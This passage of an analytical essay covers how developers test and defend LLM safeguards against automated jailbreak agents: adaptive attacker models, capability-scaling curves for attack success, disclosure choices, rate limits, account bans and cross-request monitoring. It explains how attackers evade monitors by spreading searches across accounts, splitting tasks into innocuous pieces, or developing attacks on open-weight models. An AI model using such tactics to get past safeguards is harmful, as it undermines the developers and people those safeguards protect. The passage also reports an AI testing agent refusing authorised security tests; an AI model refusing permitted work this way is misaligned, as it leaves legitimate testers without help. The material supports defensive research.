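This calculation is rough because p changes as Anvil learns during a session. The fixed and adaptive tests may also have started from different versions of the classifier. But the gap is far too wide to be explained by these details. Anvil's sessions began with strategies that had worked before, so the classifier had become very good at blocking the old attacks but only moderately better at blocking the new attacks Anvil could make from them.

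In real traffic, the success rate against Opus 5 fell by a little more than half, which is closer to the adaptive test, while the rate against Fable 5.1 fell to zero, which is closer to the replay. Zero is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, since even 30 failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%. Also, many people who try to extract hidden reasoning may copy known methods and give up when these fail. If so, a fixed test could predict ordinary misuse fairly well but be a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

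Anthropic says it can't attribute the whole fall in the success rate in real traffic to its work with Anvil, because it made several other improvements to its safeguards during the same period. The mix of users could also have changed. If the most capable attackers moved to another company's models, the success rate would fall without any change in the classifier. Anthropic claims only that better results in Anvil's tests went together with lower success rates in real traffic, which is all the figures support.

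### What a sound test reports

A sound test includes attackers that can revise their attempts against the exact version of the defence that the developer plans to release. Testers should report which attacker model they used, what it could see and which known attacks it started with. Otherwise, a failure to find a jailbreak means little. In one cyber test described by 智东西, two teams of outside experts spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. That result applies to those teams and that amount of work, and an attacker with better tools might still succeed.

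Tests should also include attacks that extend over several turns. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real use. A model may refuse a request at first, then comply after the user rephrases it or gradually changes the context.

The test should also include several attacks, because the strongest attack against one model may be one of the weakest against another. In *RedDarwin*, one new attack succeeded on 96.5% of goals during development but on only 12% against one of the new models. Another succeeded on 78% during development and 84% against the same new model, more than any other selected attack.

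The developer should repeat the test for each release. One-shot persuasion rarely worked on Fable 5, but the same kind of attack succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1. The attacker model also changed, which may explain part of the increase, but a developer that relied on the old result would have had no warning of it.

The test should also give success rates at several query budgets and the cost per success. The table compares two invented defences, assuming every request by the adaptive attacker is equally likely to succeed.

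| Measure | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that succeed | 0.4% | 3% |
| Goals reached within 100 requests | 22% | 5% |
| Goals reached within 1,000 requests | 92% | 39% |
| Requests per success | 400 | 2,000 |
| Benign refusal rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Defence A looks more than seven times as strong as Defence B in the fixed test, but an adaptive attacker needs only a fifth as many requests to defeat it. Defence B is the better choice unless most attackers copy old jailbreaks. An attacker who can send 1,000 requests per goal still defeats B on 39% of goals, so its practical value depends on whether the developer can stop attackers before they send that many.

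The cost per success has to include the failures:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successful attempts

The total cost of an attack can include requests, the attacker model's computing, replacement accounts and people's time. If a developer counts only successful searches, an attack that is cheap for a few easy goals will look cheap for every goal. The developer should also check how useful the answers are. If a jailbreak costs $100 per success but only half of the answers are usable, each usable answer costs $200.

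Finally, the benign refusal rate has to come from the same version of the defence as the attack results, with the same threshold. Anthropic did this for its latest Constitutional Classifiers by reporting refusals in real traffic alongside the results of human testing. Without that rate, a model can look stronger because it answers less often, as Fable 5 did against tree search. The attack succeeded on 5.0% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. When Franco left out attempts that got an empty reply, the rates rose to 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

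## Limiting the attacker's model, examples and queries

A developer can also make each successful jailbreak harder to find by restricting what the search needs. The attacker needs a capable model that won't refuse the task, some known jailbreaks to start from, and repeated access to the target. If the attacker sends N requests and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is N × p. A weaker attacker model or fewer starting examples would lower p, and query limits would lower N. Halving p and cutting N to a tenth would leave a twentieth of the expected successes. But restricting a resource has little effect if the attacker can easily replace it.

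### When the attacker model refuses

In one test, Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the Claude model that writes Anvil's attacks. According to 智东西, the safeguards blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% at the first request. An outsider who used Claude this way would have about 32 sessions blocked for each one that wasn't. Most blocked sessions would waste only a request or two, but every block would give Anthropic a reason to look at the account.

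The 97% may overstate the protection. Anthropic designed Anvil to get past the target's safeguards, not those of its own model, and an attacker who worked on both would probably lose fewer sessions. Researchers at the data company Scale AI reported in 2025 that a person can get a safety-trained model to serve as an attacker, and anyone can download open-weight models that won't refuse the role. For *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) started with one such model, a public version of Gemma 4 12B with its refusals already removed, and tried to restore them.

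Commercial models also differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found many universal jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others. It tested the models as targets rather than attackers, but a company whose model readily answers harmful requests may also do little to stop it from writing attacks.

One company's refusals therefore mainly affect which model an attacker uses. The protection they give depends on how much worse the next available model is at generating new jailbreaks.

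### What a weaker attacker model costs

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They modified 22 open-weight models to remove their refusals, which could have hidden an attacker's ability, and ran four attack methods, including PAIR. They tested each pair on 50 harmful goals, with up to 25 attempts per goal. Their rough measure of capability was a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

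An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a given attacker, success fell sharply once the target's score was higher than its own. Panfilov and colleagues described the relationship with a curve based on the gap between the two scores:

logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(per-goal success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

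The two constants are medians across targets, excluding four early Llama models that didn't fit. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. The table gives the curve's predictions for that attacker and for a hypothetical one that scores 80%.

| Target's score | Success with the 62% attacker | Success with the 80% attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 91% |
| 62% | 31% | 68% |
| 80% | 9% | 31% |
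| 90% | 2% | 10% |

If refusals forced an attacker to use the weaker model against a target that scores 80%, the expected success rate would fall from 31% of goals to 9%. This useful reduction would last only until someone released a better open-weight model. Because a deployed system can become easier to break without changing, Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears. They also advise developers to measure how well a new model attacks others before releasing it.

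The curve is a rough guide, because it uses general capability as a stand-in for skill at attack or defence. The four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their capability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that some of these models refused too many requests in general and that one had been trained on attacks. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores on social-science questions than with its scores on science and mathematics, so persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge. But the study shows only a correlation, and answering psychology questions is a poor measure of the ability to persuade.

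Panfilov and colleagues use the same curve to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. They treat a human tester as a model that scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Unlike the four attack methods, however, people use what they discover on one goal when they attempt the next.

Experiments with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, show that attackers can also differ greatly for other reasons. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four such models hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets about 70 harmful goals. They counted an attack as successful only when the target's reply got the highest score for harmful detail. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the goals, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed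 its plan to the target, and sometimes dropped its role as attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue, but typically after it had recognised that the jailbreak had worked. A refusal at that point is too late, because the target has already given the harmful answer, so the early blocks in Anthropic's test are more valuable than they appear from the overall rate alone.

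The target mattered at least as much as the attacker. With the four attackers' successes combined, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximally harmful reply for 2.9% of the goals and DeepSeek-V3 for 90%. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the harmful requests to the targets directly, no target gave a maximally harmful reply to more than 4.3% of them. Each target had many more chances to fail in the conversations than with a single direct request, so persuasion may not explain the whole difference.

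The paper's best-known figure, an overall success rate of 97.14%, means that at least one of the 36 pairings succeeded on 68 of the 70 goals. If every pairing independently had only a 10% chance on each goal, at least one would still succeed on about 98% of them:

1 − 0.9^36 ≈ 0.977

So the 97% doesn't mean that a typical reasoning model can jailbreak a typical target.

Special training can also make up for a lack of general capability. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), in a part added later, describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters that succeeded against much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer targets. A small trained attacker may therefore need retraining, and more queries, each time the target changes.

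### Whether to publish attacks

Known attacks are harder to restrict than models because nobody can withdraw what is already public. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes open-source testing tools that together offer hundreds of ways to alter a prompt. Researchers can still decide whether to publish new attacks.

Publishing lets developers test their own safeguards, including small companies that can't afford a team of testers. It also lets other researchers check the claim, which matters because judges in this field so often mistake refusals for successes. One good example is enough to start jailbreak proliferation, and attackers share jailbreaks among themselves anyway, so secrecy may leave only the defenders uninformed.

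The main objection to publishing attacks is that each one can become a seed example, even if it no longer works on its own, as in the *GPTFUZZER* experiments. Hagendorff and colleagues found that their attacker models mostly used the kinds of persuasion named in their instructions and produced little that was new. If that is typical, publishing a new strategy gives attacker models an approach they probably wouldn't have generated without it.

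Which of these arguments is stronger depends on how new the attack is. Another variant of a known type of attack helps neither attackers nor developers much, and publishing it lets others check the result. An attack with a new mechanism could help both a great deal, but attackers can use it the day it is published, while a developer may need days or weeks to block it. This is a good reason to delay publication, but not to keep the attack secret forever.

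Suppose a researcher notifies the developer of an attack and publishes it W days later. The developer needs D days to block it, and attackers would have found it on their own after T days. The number of days on which attackers can use it is then

max(0, D − min(W, T))

With D = 10 and T = 60, publishing at once gives attackers ten days, and waiting two weeks gives them none. If attackers would find the attack on their own after three days, waiting gives them seven days instead of ten. Delay never gives attackers more time in this model, because the developer starts work as soon as the notice arrives. In practice, a developer might put the work off until the deadline, or never do it if the researcher sets none. The notice also protects only the users of companies that receive it, so a researcher should tell every developer whose models the attack is known to affect.

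### What researchers chose to withhold

Scale AI described its method but kept the prompts private and released only selected parts of the conversations. One reason it gave for publishing was that the technique was simple and a dedicated team would find it anyway. If so, withholding the prompts stops people who would only have copied them but does little to stop such a team. Developers can still learn about the weakness from the description.

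OpenAI published an account of how it trained GPT-Red but withheld the model to keep its abilities away from people who hijack AI agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. The case for secrecy is stronger for GPT-Red than for a single prompt, because a prompt loses most of its value once developers block it, whereas GPT-Red can keep writing new ones. Few attackers could build a replacement, because OpenAI used some of its largest computing runs to train GPT-Red. However, withholding the model also prevents other companies from testing their agents with it and outsiders from repeating OpenAI's experiments.

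The security firm Dreadnode withheld much less. Its testing agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a mid-sized open-weight model from Meta, in about three hours. The firm published some of the model's replies word for word, including dangerous technical instructions. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the paper, told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta beforehand. He said the work was meant mainly to raise awareness and demonstrate the research, and that the underlying techniques were already public.

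That is a reasonable defence of publishing the techniques, but not the replies. Dreadnode could have cut the dangerous details and shown the originals to selected reviewers, who could have checked the result without spreading the instructions. Advance notice would have helped less than usual, because people who have downloaded an open-weight model keep their copies whatever Meta changes. But Meta could have used the results to improve later versions, and companies that run the model for customers could have added guards.

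The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated search found universal jailbreaks for guards deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers told both companies before publication, and both developed specific countermeasures. The public account leaves out the attack texts, the code and some details of the method.

Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, so leaving out the details probably gave defenders useful time. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the result was the first of its kind that they knew of, so readers who can't run the attack don't have to rely on the institute's word alone. For a new attack that is hard to reproduce, withholding the details and having other companies confirm the result gives most of the benefits of full publication with much less of the risk.

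### Rate limits and account bans

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. It slows a search but rarely stops it, because an attacker can open more accounts. The institute's two searches took about 660,000 and 800,000 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, one account would need almost two years to send 660,000, but 100 accounts would need less than a week. A much lower limit would shut out businesses that send thousands of legitimate requests a day. The searches cost only about $330 and $210, so price is no obstacle either.

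Account bans can be more effective because each failed attempt puts the attacker's account at risk. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and its researchers note that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. So although the search defeated the guards, an ordinary customer might have been banned before finishing it.

To see how much difference bans could make, suppose a developer bans an account at its fifth flagged request, and the guard flags 10% of an attacker's requests. Each account would then last 50 requests on average. The table combines these invented figures with the number of requests that real searches needed.

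| Search | Requests | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anvil's first substantial leak of hidden reasoning | 435 | about 9 |
| One of Anvil's hardest cyber tasks, on average | 2,800 | about 56 |
| UK AISI's search against Anthropic's guards | 660,000 | about 13,200 |

Nine accounts would be much easier to obtain and hide than thousands. Bans therefore protect best against searches that rely on huge numbers of requests, and they become less useful as attacker models need fewer. In the tests of hidden reasoning, according to 智东西, human experts sent about 2.04 million requests in total, while Anvil sent about 132,000. An attacker who wanted one particular answer would usually need more than the 435 requests Anvil sent before its first success.

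### Monitoring across many requests

The UK AISI researchers advise developers to use batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. They doubt that better classifiers would be enough, because an attacker can repeat the same kind of search against an improved classifier. They also recommend layers of defence, so that a search directed at one safeguard doesn't defeat the whole system.

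Monitoring of this kind can detect an attacker whose individual requests give little away. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's requests, independently of one another. Over 1,000 requests, the user gets 0.5 flags on average, and the chance of five or more is

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2 + 0.5³/6 + 0.5⁴/24) ≈ 0.00017

or about 1 in 5,800. An attacker with 10% of requests flagged would almost certainly pass five long before the thousandth request.

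Still, among a million ordinary users with 1,000 requests each, about 170 would reach five flags by chance. False flags from the same user also aren't independent, because a biologist keeps asking about biology. If the guard flagged 2% of a biologist's requests, 1,000 requests would produce about 20 flags. A high count is therefore a good reason to have someone review the account rather than ban it automatically.

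Counting flags per account also misses an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts. To catch this, a monitor has to link the accounts, for example by finding near-identical requests that arrive within a short time. Counting flags also fails when an attacker splits a task into harmless-looking pieces, because the guard flags none of them. The monitor then has to examine unflagged requests together.

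Anthropic combines automated detection with human review. Before it released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it added an option to switch the tool off for accounts with signs of misuse, a milder response than a ban. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, a system that investigates patterns across many users with little or no human involvement. It plans to begin with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

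Such investigations need stored records, so they conflict to some extent with users' privacy. In March 2026, Anthropic finished an internal review of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It has since begun a larger project on retention for certain future models.

A company cannot monitor requests that attackers send to other models. An attacker can develop methods on an open-weight model, as the agents in *Claudini* did, and query the commercial target only at the end. The attacks in *RedDarwin* were less effective on models they had not been developed against, but many still worked. Limits on queries therefore protect best when an attack needs feedback from the target itself.

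### The cost to honest testers

All these restrictions also affect people who test models for legitimate reasons. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode's agent sometimes refused to set up authorised tests because the model behind it treated the request as harmful. For this reason, his team used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge. Skye and Eam's project was meant to make a model safer, but they left biological and medical questions out of their tests to avoid triggering safeguards. They therefore didn't test two of the subjects in which a failure could do the most harm.

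*ATTCK-R* (2026) notes that most safety-trained models refuse to act as attackers, so researchers can repeat one another's tests only if a willing model is available. If that model is weak, the tests will make targets look safer than they are. On Panfilov and colleagues' curve, a tester with the 62% attacker could report less than a third of the success rate that a criminal with the 80% attacker would achieve.

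Monitoring causes a similar problem, since automated testing looks much like an automated attack. A developer can give approved testers accounts that its safeguards don't block. Anthropic gave American and British government testers several early versions of its classifiers, and its roadmap provides for exempting trusted users from some safeguards.

Exemptions from safety filters can create a weakness. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors had access to models without bioweapon filters. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded in its report that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. Before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have gained access by taking a job as a tester.

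The setting that stopped the filters from blocking anything also stopped them from recording what they flagged, so no reviewer saw it. Anthropic could find misuse only by going back through the raw transcripts. A developer can avoid this by checking testers' identities itself, limiting each exemption to the subjects and dates a project needs, and recording flagged requests even when the filters let them through.
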